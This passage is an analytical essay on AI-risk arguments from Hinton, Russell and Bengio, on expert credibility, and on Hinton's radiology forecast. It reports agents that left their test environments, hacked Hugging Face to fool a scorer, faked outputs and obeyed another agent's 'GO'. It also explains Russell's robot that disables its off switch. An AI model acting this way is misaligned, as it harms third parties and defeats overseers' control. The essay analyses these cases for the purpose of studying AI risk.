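Hinton's remaining premise is a generalisation from nature. He often asks for examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He concedes that a baby controls its mother by crying, and his proposal to give AI "maternal instincts" comes from this example. Russell makes a similar comparison with gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans decide. Voters control officials who know more than they do, but those officials are at most slightly more intelligent than the voters.

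The animal comparison leaves out the advantage people have from building AI. Gorillas did not design humans and could not test them first. Hinton gave an example of this advantage when he told the senators that engineers can freeze a chatbot and measure its biases, whereas a person who knows about a test changes their behaviour. The advantage may not last. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year", the new evidence includes early signs of situational awareness, such as a model recognising that it is in a test.

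Hinton does not claim to know that people will lose control of AI. He told the senators that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". Romero (2023), in *The Missing Piece in Geoffrey Hinton's Newfound Fear of AI Existential Risk*, pointed out that many of Hinton's listeners miss this: "He's not worried because he knows, but because he doesn't know." Such ignorance is a good reason to take precautions, but a weaker reason to believe that catastrophe is likely.

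### Russell's wrongly specified objective

Russell's argument is older and more exact. He published its core in 2014 in "Of Myths and Moonshine", a comment on the website Edge. The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", only for Leo Szilard to conceive the nuclear chain reaction within a day.

Russell set consciousness aside at the start. What worried him was a machine's ability to make good decisions, where "good" means that they score well on whatever objective its designers supplied. With the fuller version in *Human Compatible* (2019), the argument runs:

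1. Engineers usually build a machine to achieve a fixed objective. (goals)
2. Nobody can write down everything people care about, so the objective will leave something out. (goals)
3. A powerful optimiser will often push whatever its objective omits to an extreme. (goals)
4. A machine can rarely achieve its objective once somebody has switched it off or changed the objective, so it has a reason to prevent both. (goals)
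5. A machine more capable than people could succeed in preventing them. (minds)

The third premise, a fact about optimisation, is that if a machine's objective depends on only some of the quantities it controls, it can set the others to any value. Suppose a machine runs a dam and its only objective is to maximise electricity. It produces 1,000 units, plus 0.01 units for every percent of the river it diverts. The machine will divert the whole river to produce 1,001 units, a gain of 0.1 percent, because the fish and the farms downstream are not part of its objective. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

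The designers could try to correct the mistake by switching the machine off, but the fourth premise suggests that it would resist. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, and observes that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose success is worth 1 and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it disables the switch, its expected score is 1 minus a penalty for the effort, so disabling the switch is the better choice whenever the penalty is less than 0.1. An objective that contains nothing about obeying people is enough to produce this behavior, without any fear of death or survival instinct. Russell's remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want.

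None of these premises depends on neural networks, so an outsider can check the argument fairly easily. But it describes an idealised machine that maximises an explicit objective. Engineers train a chatbot by adjusting billions of connections until its behaviour scores well, without writing in such an objective, and the result may be a set of habits rather than the single-minded pursuit of a goal. A modern language model is also far better at working out what people mean than the god who granted Midas's wish. Whether Russell's argument applies to such models depends on what training produces, which Hinton and Bengio are better placed to judge.

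### Bengio on goal-seeking and competition

Bengio's essay of 2023 supplies some of what Russell's argument needs. He defined a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans, and asked how one might come about. His answer, slightly condensed, has six premises:

1. Brains are biological machines, so a machine can in principle be as intelligent as a person. (minds)
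2. A computer that could learn as well as a person would overtake people, because it can pool the experience of its copies and read far more. (networks)
3. Engineers already know how to train AI to pursue goals, at least at some level of performance. (networks)
4. A goal-seeking AI more intelligent than people could do catastrophic harm unless its goals protect human well-being, and nobody knows how to ensure that they do. (goals and networks)
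5. Competition between companies and between armies favours more powerful and more autonomous AI. (institutions)
6. Even if somebody found a safe design, others could build an unsafe one, by mistake or on purpose. (institutions)

Bengio said that the first four premises show only that a rogue AI *could* exist. His argument that one might well exist relies on human behaviour. In the simplest route he described, the recipe becomes widely available and one person who wants to kill a great many people can follow it. In the accidental route, each company gives its systems a little more freedom because the freer ones work better, and customers and rivals then copy whatever succeeds. Bengio compared this to evolution. He also used corporations to show what a slightly wrong objective can do. Society wants useful goods from them but tells them to maximise profit within the law, and a powerful enough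 corporation finds loopholes or lobbies to change the law.

Bengio's essay of September 2026 explains more fully why training should produce goal-seeking. A model first learns to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward, then trains the model by trial and error to reason through problems, carry out tasks with software tools, and behave in ways that human raters like. After training, the model behaves as if rewards were still coming. He says that words such as "seek" are shorthand here, as when people say that a plant seeks sunlight, but that they are useful for making predictions. To anticipate how a more capable system would behave, he suggests asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Staying in operation and gaining control would help such a seeker achieve almost any goal.

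Knowledge of neural networks contributes most to the case here. If Bengio is right, training pushes networks to approximate the kind of machine Russell described, a consistent maximiser. How closely they approximate it is an empirical question, and it matters because a system with many loosely connected habits would be less dangerous.

The competition premise has some support from the companies' own words. *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (Breunig, 2026) quotes an OpenAI job advertisement for the team that trains its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The advertisement describes the aim as "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents. Breunig gives a commercial reason for this, which is that a coding agent that gives up early would disappoint its users. But companies can resist competitive pressure, and Bengio has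 become more insistent about this. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), he said that the race "is the product of choices", made by companies that could slow down if they wanted to. The premise is therefore a prediction of what will happen if nobody intervenes.

The 2023 argument also has a gap, because it puts a rogue AI in a world otherwise much like that of 2023. By the time anyone can build one, people may have many other systems of similar ability to help defend them. This would be reassuring only if those systems were reliable and defence were about as easy as attack.

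The three pioneers' arguments should not count as three independent reasons for worry, because they all rely on subgoals, and a flaw in the idea of instrumental convergence would damage all of them. Bengio's and Hinton's arguments also share the premise about copies. Bengio thanked Hinton in particular for comments on the draft of *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, and the essay cites Russell's *Human Compatible*.

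### What the agent incidents of 2026 add

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving each other messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

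Two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had found a way to cheat within hours, but they believed the automatic scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating. Their most common reason for attacking Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

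The incident fits Russell's argument best. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could solve the tasks, but the agents pursued a passing score, and that difference led to a break-in at another company. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway, so the cause was not that the agents took their instructions too literally. This agrees with Hinton's remark that a smart AI would work out what people meant, but it makes the remark less reassuring, because the agent did not act on what it had worked out.

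It also supports Bengio's account of training. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that training then reinforced the cheating. When many copies of a model share their updates, a trick that earns a reward for some copies becomes more likely in all of them.

The evidence for instrumental convergence is mixed. OpenAI says that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected access, credentials and information that might be useful to the group. This fits the theory's prediction that agents will acquire resources for unspecified later use. The theory also predicts self-preservation, but Greenblatt describes agents recruiting "sacrificial" colleagues, which deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn about the scorer. Some agents refused to take part, and one called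 the hacking "clearly unethical". Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, argues that the concept is too vague to predict much and criticises how people have applied it to this attack. The sacrificial agents illustrate the problem. A defender of the theory can say that survival matters to an agent only when it helps with the goal, but if the theory allows for both self-preservation and self-sacrifice, its defenders need to specify in advance when to expect each.

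*The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, by ndurner, quotes a distinction between the agents' means and their ends. Their means were misaligned, because they used forbidden methods, but their ends were not, because they aimed only to pass the test. This distinction holds for most of what the investigators found, though less well for the agents that drifted from their own tasks to the group's. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a lasting aim such as escaping human control. The pioneers' arguments do not require such an aim, however, and the robot in Russell's coffee example has a harmless one.

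Hinton went further than the evidence on one point. Ma reports him as saying that the agents conspired to deceive human researchers about what they had done. The agents did fake outputs in more than 7 percent of the transcripts, although these were tests that anyone could easily spot. But Greenblatt found that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" and were mostly trying to trick the automatic scorer. In July, before these findings, Fortune (2026) quoted the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as seeing no sign of scheming or of trying to mislead users, a view that now looks too generous to the agents.

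Newport, a computer scientist, calls the idea that a language model might develop malicious intent "nonsensical" and blames OpenAI for running unpredictable systems carelessly. None of the pioneers' arguments depend on malice, and carelessness is part of Bengio's argument. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not run them on these tests. An internal team noticed both the messages and the unintended internet access in late May, but the people handling security in July did not learn of their significance. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It also found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product made attacks on infrastructure over a hundred times less likely.

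A sceptic can fairly conclude that known precautions would have prevented much of this. Bengio can answer that a leading company had the precautions and did not use them. OpenAI was not the only company with such problems. According to The Decoder, a METR study in May had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Anthropic, Google and Meta also contributed models to the study. OpenAI did pause some of its training after the attack and kept its largest planned run on hold, which supports Bengio's claim that companies can slow down.

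The incident is also relevant to the hope that other AI systems would defend people against a rogue one. Some of the agents objected, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. But when one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. AI systems that accept orders from any other agent would do little to protect people from a rogue one.

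The attack itself does not support Hinton's comparison of brains and digital networks, because the agents coordinated slowly, by writing messages as humans do, rather than by merging connection strengths. It also does not help to decide whether the agents understand language as people do. They were highly competent, and found software flaws nobody had known about, but in a field where answers are easy to check and models get a lot of practice.

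Above all, the incident cannot test whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. These agents could get past some security systems, but they also got in one another's way, misjudged the scorer and left records that investigators could read. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, eleven days after the agents had rebuilt their message board, and staff then began shutting the tests down. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few separate escapes and found hundreds of agents working together. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Whether it was the last depends on how much more capable the next systems are and whether people can still read the records they leave.

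## Whether building neural networks makes someone an expert on their dangers

Goldman's second test is credentials, and the pioneers have about the best a computer scientist can have. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the Turing Award for getting neural networks to learn, and Russell's textbook explains how to build intelligent machines. None of this work required them to find out whether people could keep control of such machines, so a critic can accept their credentials and still see no reason to defer to them about human extinction.

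### Why a builder may be a poor judge

In 1924 Thomas Midgley, the American chemist who had developed leaded petrol, poured the lead additive over his hands at a press conference to show that it was safe. Public health scientists had already warned, correctly, that lead from car exhausts would poison people. Midgley knew more than they did about how lead behaves in an engine, but the dispute was about its effects on the body.

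AI's builders may be in Midgley's position. Someone who trains neural networks soon learns whether an idea works, because they can see whether the error falls. Forty years of such feedback can produce very good hunches about training, but it gives no practice at judging whether people could control a machine that was far better than them at nearly everything. The answer also depends on things computer scientists rarely study, such as whether a company would halt a profitable project, how well it guards its secrets from spies, and what a government would do if a rival got ahead.

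Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, points out that most AI researchers specialise in one branch of the subject, such as computer vision, which doesn't make them experts in the others. "A software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert," he writes, as quoted in Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent and was criticising researchers who dismiss the risk, so the objection applies to LeCun's reassurance as much as to Hinton's warning.

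The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do original work in a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with the people who do that work. An outsider can acquire interactional expertise by talking to those people for long enough. Collins spent decades among physicists who look for gravitational waves, without doing any of the physics. In a test that Nature reported in 2006, he and a physicist answered the same technical questions in writing. Of the nine other physicists who compared the answers, seven could not tell which were Collins's, and two took him for the physicist.

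In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne described people who pass judgment in a field where they lack the experts' evidence or skills. One of his examples was Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who insisted, wrongly, that large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne also noted that many questions belong to several fields at once, so almost anyone who answers them is trespassing in at least one. AI risk is such a question. Trespassers can argue that their skills carry over to the new field, but they need to give some reason to think so. The pioneers differ widely in how well they could argue this.

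### Hinton and maternal instincts

Hinton is open about some of his limits. When a Canadian senator asked him in February 2026 how to protect data held by American companies, he replied that he was "not an expert on cybersecurity or privacy" and could not say anything sensible about it. He also called himself "a complete amateur at policy", according to the Senate of Canada transcript. He still gave opinions on taxation and unemployment, but the senators knew he did not regard these as expert opinions.

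Hinton made no such disclaimer about the existential threat. Yet he described his present role as educating the public, and when the committee's chair asked about safety research, he named two colleagues at the University of Toronto, David Duvenaud and Roger Grosse. He said Grosse had encouraged him to take an interest in safety several years earlier. In Collins and Evans's terms, Hinton has contributory expertise in how networks learn and something closer to interactional expertise in how to control them. Shivaune Field reported for Forbes Australia that, at the Hinton Lectures in November, he said the central difficulty was that being intelligent is very different from "wanting what we want", a point safety researchers had been making for more than a decade. His endorsement has some value because he can follow their reasoning better than most people, but on this half of the argument he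 is mainly passing on other people's work.

Hinton's own contribution is the proposal to give AI maternal instincts. In August, Fortune (2025) reported his argument that a machine built to care for people as a mother cares for her baby would protect them even after it became more intelligent than they are. He thinks most such "AI mothers" would want to keep the instinct, because they would not want people to die. This last step is plausible because, although a system that can rewrite itself might remove a rule that gets in its way, one that cared about people would see that removing the care would put them in danger.

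The proposal lacks a method. Hinton told the senators that "we don't even know if it is possible" and asked for more research. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers do not have. TechCentral.ie's *Geoffrey Hinton*, which relays his criticism, adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, and that a simulation guarantees nothing once the incentives change. It names Fei-Fei Li, a leading computer vision researcher, as another critic of the idea. Thagard's point about chemistry is not decisive, since safety depends on how the machine behaves, whatever it is made of. The point about guarantees is stronger, since some human mothers neglect their children even after millions of years of evolution.

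The comparison also has a problem, because a baby can make its mother get up at night, but she decides where it lives, what it eats and what it may touch. Maternal instincts in an AI might prevent extinction, but people looked after this way would still have lost control of their future, even if they were safe and comfortable.

LeCun liked Hinton's idea of giving AI "maternal instincts". TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes him as calling it "a simplified version" of his own "objective-driven AI", in which engineers would hardwire a system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people give it, subject to guardrails. He and Hinton agree more about the remedy than about the danger. LeCun's design deals with the control problem only if someone can specify the objectives and guardrails correctly, a difficulty Russell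 was working on before either of them.

### Russell and the off switch

Russell has contributory expertise in the control problem itself. His best-known technical result on it comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which he wrote with three colleagues at Berkeley, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel. The robot in the coffee example disables its off switch because it is certain that fetching coffee is all that matters. Russell and his colleagues asked whether it would still do so if it were unsure what people want.

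The robot is considering an action that has some value U to the person it works for, and it doesn't know U. It has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce what it intends to do and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off. If the person knows what they want, they will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative. Waiting is then worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, and this can never be less than the better of the other two options:

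E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the values the robot thinks U might have. The robot leaves its switch alone because a person who reaches for it gives the robot new information. If the robot is already certain about U, the two sides are equal and it gains nothing by waiting.

Suppose that the action is worth either +10 or −10. The table shows how the robot's choice depends on its confidence that the value is +10, and on how often the person makes the wrong decision. The numbers are illustrative.

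| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person never errs | Value of waiting, if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

At 60 percent confidence, the robot does much better by waiting for a person, even one who makes mistakes. At 95 percent, it does better to ignore a person who errs one time in ten. This is the main weakness of the scheme, because a machine that learns about people will become more confident and so less willing to be switched off. That would be harmless if its confidence were justified, but Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the robot can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command when programmers make a mistake in its model of what people might value, which is when people most need an off switch.

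The theorem, like Russell's wider argument, may not apply to chatbots, which contain no explicit list of things people might want with a probability for each. Russell, rather than Hinton or Bengio, risks speaking outside his expertise when the question is what training puts inside a large network.

### Bengio and Scientist AI

Bengio has tried to combine the two kinds of knowledge. He wants AI without the goal-seeking that he thinks today's training produces. In his talk *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) compared that training with preparing an actor to imitate or please people. He would rather train something like a psychologist, who tries to work out why people say what they say. His organisation, LawZero, calls such a system Scientist AI. Its core is a "predictor" that estimates how likely statements are to be true, without favouring any answer. The 80,000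 Hours (2026) interview summary, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, likens the predictor to a weather model, which forecasts the weather without favouring any outcome.

In July 2026 Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design and a mathematical case for its safety. It would work roughly like this:

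1. Software relabels the training text. A sentence from a website becomes a record that a certain person said it, with the source and date. Only such things as direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. The predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given all these records. If many people write that the Earth is flat, it should conclude that they hold a false belief.
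3. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world, so it has no reason to learn to steer events. This excludes the usual kind of reinforcement learning.
4. Before the system releases an answer or allows an action, the predictor estimates how much harm this might do. If the risk is too high, the system withholds it.

The safety case concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous predictor. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, this chance is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that perform equally well in training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000.

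Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious catastrophe would require the predictor to understate the danger many times in a coordinated way. If it had to understate the danger on 20 separate checks, with a probability of one half on each, only about one predictor in a million would do so on all 20 by chance. But the errors may not be independent. A general tendency to understate danger would produce all 20 at once, making R far larger. C is just as hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues argue that it should be small because nothing in training favours harmful predictors, but they do not measure it. They also list requirements for the relabelling software without providing a finished algorithm.

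*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that even an honest predictor could be dangerous. Asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent. Bengio's design partly addresses this, because its fourth step also checks the consequences of releasing an answer. The essay's other main objection is that good science requires action. For example, ice cream sales and drownings rise together because hot weather causes both. Someone who can run experiments can test that explanation, but someone who can only read the figures needs extra assumptions to reach it. A commenter replied that some of those assumptions are easy to find. For instance, causes generally precede effects, and people usually describe causes correctly, so their writing contains much causal knowledge.

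The most common criticism is that the world wants agents. Commenting on the 80,000 Hours interview, a reader called Linch imagined one army whose AI advises soldiers where to aim and another whose AI shoots. Another reader, Michael Dickens, expected many users to skip the safety questions and ask Scientist AI how to build a superintelligence. Bengio says he has since extended the design to agents by asking the predictor which action would achieve a user's goal safely. However, the July paper's proof does not cover the safety of agents built on top of the predictor, so the version with commercial appeal has the weaker guarantee. A full-sized model would also cost billions of dollars to train, and critics doubt that it would arrive in time.

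Whether or not Scientist AI works, Bengio now does original research on the danger he warns about, and this has changed his warning. In the interview, recorded in April 2026, he said that people using AI to seize power had become a more likely catastrophe than accidental loss of control, partly because he now saw a technical way to avoid losing control. Anyone who doubts the method should equally doubt that comparison, because it depends on how well Bengio judges his own invention.

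### How much AI researchers know about safety

Severin Field's 2025 survey gives some idea of how common the pioneers' position is. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) took part. Two-thirds were academics. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. The table omits one of the eight, "machine learning algorithms", which everybody knew.

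| Term | Rough meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | getting AI to pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | different goals leading to the same intermediate aims | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI doing what people would want if they were wiser | 77% |
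| Logistic regression | a basic way to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | choosing the model with the lowest average error on the data | 43% |
| Markov random fields | a way to represent how variables depend on one another | 41% |

All three pioneers rely on instrumental convergence in their warnings, but 63 percent of the respondents barely knew the term, and only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. More than 40 percent were just as unfamiliar with two standard ideas from their own subject, so some of the ignorance reflects how specialised the field has become. Respondents could also understand the idea without knowing the term. About half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts.

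In Field's survey, people who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about the risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

Field's figures are too weak to support much of that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. The sample included about ten safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also supported Field's study. Probably only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs, because every average given for the group is a whole number of sevenths. These few people knew the terms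 and were very worried, and they alone could have produced much of the correlation. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about them, and a correlation can't distinguish between the two. Nine in ten of those invited didn't reply, so the respondents may already have been unusually interested in the subject.

Bengio's history also counts against Field's explanation, because he disregarded the danger despite knowing the research. He told 80,000 Hours that he had known of the danger for more than a decade before ChatGPT, had read Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, and had supervised a student, David Krueger, who pressed the arguments on him.

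Field also ran an experiment. He had a computer assign each participant at random to read one of four texts, and asked them to rate nine statements about AI before and after:

- an excerpt from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine"
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a warning that is mostly about other technologies
- part of *Situational Awareness*, in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes a dramatic near future
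- a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, for comparison, which mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction

Readers found Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Worry rose slightly after the readings, though not by enough to rule out chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Field concluded that arguments backed by experts were "generally" received better than alarming scenarios or journalism. The experiment could not show that Russell's name made his text more convincing, because the texts also made different arguments. Testing that would have required giving some readers Russell's words under an unknown author's name. Since 87 people finished, about 22 per text, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

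### Whether the specialists are better judges

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, another LessWrong essay, argues that nobody is a real expert on AI's dangers. It responds to a friend of its author who had dismissed AI risk until Hinton spoke up, and who, in the essay's view, then changed his mind too much. The essay grants that the three deep-learning pioneers backed neural networks when most of the field did not, but argues that they did so partly for the wrong reason, namely that networks resembled brains. It adds that they know less about the latest models than the people building them, and that no one can forecast superintelligent AI as physicists could forecast the power of an atomic bomb. It concludes that the pioneers' views deserve more weight than most other sources, but that any individual expert's view deserves less weight on this question than on most others.

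That advice is sensible, but the essay would also give less weight to researchers whose approach to AI has achieved less than deep learning, such as Judea Pearl, who is worried about AI risk, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not. By that rule, Russell's views would count for less than LeCun's, although Russell has spent far longer on the problem of control. Success in building powerful AI is a much better reason to trust someone's judgement of how powerful it may become than their judgement of whether people could restrain it.

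If builders are not the right people to ask, we could ask those who study AI safety for a living, but many of them may have chosen the field because they were already worried. Hinton told the senators that Duvenaud and Grosse work on safety because they "care a lot about the future of humanity". Similarly, in a 2009 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, roughly seven in ten specialists in the philosophy of religion leaned towards belief in God, compared with about one in seven philosophers overall. Few people would take this as proof that studying the arguments leads to faith, since believers are more likely to take up the subject. Hinton and Bengio are less open to this doubt because they chose AI for other reasons and became worried only later.

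Some specialists are hard to dismiss as outsiders to the technology. Paul Christiano worked on training AI from human feedback, led alignment research at OpenAI and later headed safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. Both made public statements in autumn 2026 that can be compared with an earlier estimate by Hinton.

| | What might happen | Period | Estimate |
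|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction | none stated | 10 to 20% |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | a decade | more than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takes over, if companies take no proactive steps | three years | near 50% |

Hinton's and Hubinger's figures come from Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Christiano gave Patel the one-year estimate in *Paul Christiano* (2026), and EconoTimes reported his other estimate in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). The rows describe different events. By a takeover, Christiano means that AI systems "call the shots" on Earth and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Wells quotes him in *Driverless* (2026) as thinking it reasonably likely that many people would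 die, which is short of extinction.

Even so, the specialists are at least as alarmed as Hinton, and Christiano's warning is much more urgent, so discounting Hinton because he is not a safety researcher is no reason to worry less. The specialists are also more precise about where the danger lies. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low but worries about superintelligence that emerges when AI improves itself. He said Anthropic has no plan yet for making such a system safe and is "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on scalable oversight, wrote in the same exchange that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

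These statements are not a fair sample of specialists' views. Christiano spoke at lectures named after Hinton, and Hubinger was supporting a colleague who had just resigned in protest. Specialists who expect things to go well had less reason to speak up that autumn. Both men also have ties to the companies they were describing, and Christiano had joined OpenAI's board in September.

Safety experts also disagree about what would work. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, and that he hopes AI systems will find the solution themselves while they are rapidly improving. Bengio calls using untrusted AI to design its successors a "crazy, dangerous bet".

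## The pioneers' record of predictions

Goldman thought an expert's record might be the best evidence available to a layperson. Hinton's critics usually begin with what he said about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. At a machine learning conference in Toronto in 2016, he said that people should stop training them. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, a period that ended in 2026. He compared working radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run over the edge of a cliff "but hasn't yet looked down", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*.

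Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists and that hospitals would soon have little use for new radiologists. The first prediction has been much more accurate than the second.

### How well AI reads scans

The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other, software gave each mammogram a risk score, used to determine whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

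| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

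In this trial a radiologist still looked at every image, so it does not show that AI reads better alone. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's software, comes closer to testing that. It compared the software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The software caught 54.1 percent of cancers and the radiologists 43.7 percent. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months, long enough for cancers to appear that were hard to see at first. Out of every 1,000 women without cancer, the software would have raised a false alarm for 57 and the radiologists for 48. When the researchers tried the software at 12 sites, the new images differed enough from the old ones that it needed a new threshold for raising the alarm.

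The European Society of Breast Imaging is more cautious in *ESR Essentials*. It found that software beat radiologists in experiments where both read a prepared set of cases, but only roughly matched the radiologists' earlier results on ordinary, consecutive screening patients.

Mammography also suits AI unusually well, because the images are all of one kind and there is one main thing to look for. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) is a test of 50 difficult cases that include CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays. In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues reported that the best general-purpose model of the time diagnosed 51 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 45 percent for trainees and 83 percent for qualified radiologists. That was in November 2025, and newer models may have closed some of the gap.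 A harder version of the test lets models answer "I don't know", but The Decoder reported that many of the 16 models tested gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence.

Hinton's claim about accuracy was therefore roughly right for screening mammograms by the end of the ten years he gave, but wrong for radiology as a whole.

### Why the jobs survived

The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, an economist told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The American College of Radiology puts the growth at 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. Either way, there are too few. In May 2026 American employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay was $571,000 in 2025. Specialist training takes five or six years, so if hospitals had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, the supply of new radiologists would have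 stopped in the early 2020s, during a shortage.

Hinton admits that his prediction about radiologists was wrong. In February 2026 Sharon Burey, a physician, praised his "foresight" about radiologists at a hearing of Canada's Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology. A few minutes later Hinton told the senators that the prediction "didn't come to pass". He explained that health care is an "elastic market", meaning that people will take as much of it as anyone can provide. Radiologists did start using AI, but the number of scans grew, and they now use it to work through many more images.

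He gave a second reason in June, in the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), saying that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student, a doctor who did not much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans. Most radiologists also advise other doctors and talk to patients, and some carry out procedures. Hinton added that he had not thought of the prediction as a public statement, since it was "just a lecture at a hospital", but Quiroz-Gutierrez describes him making it on a conference stage.

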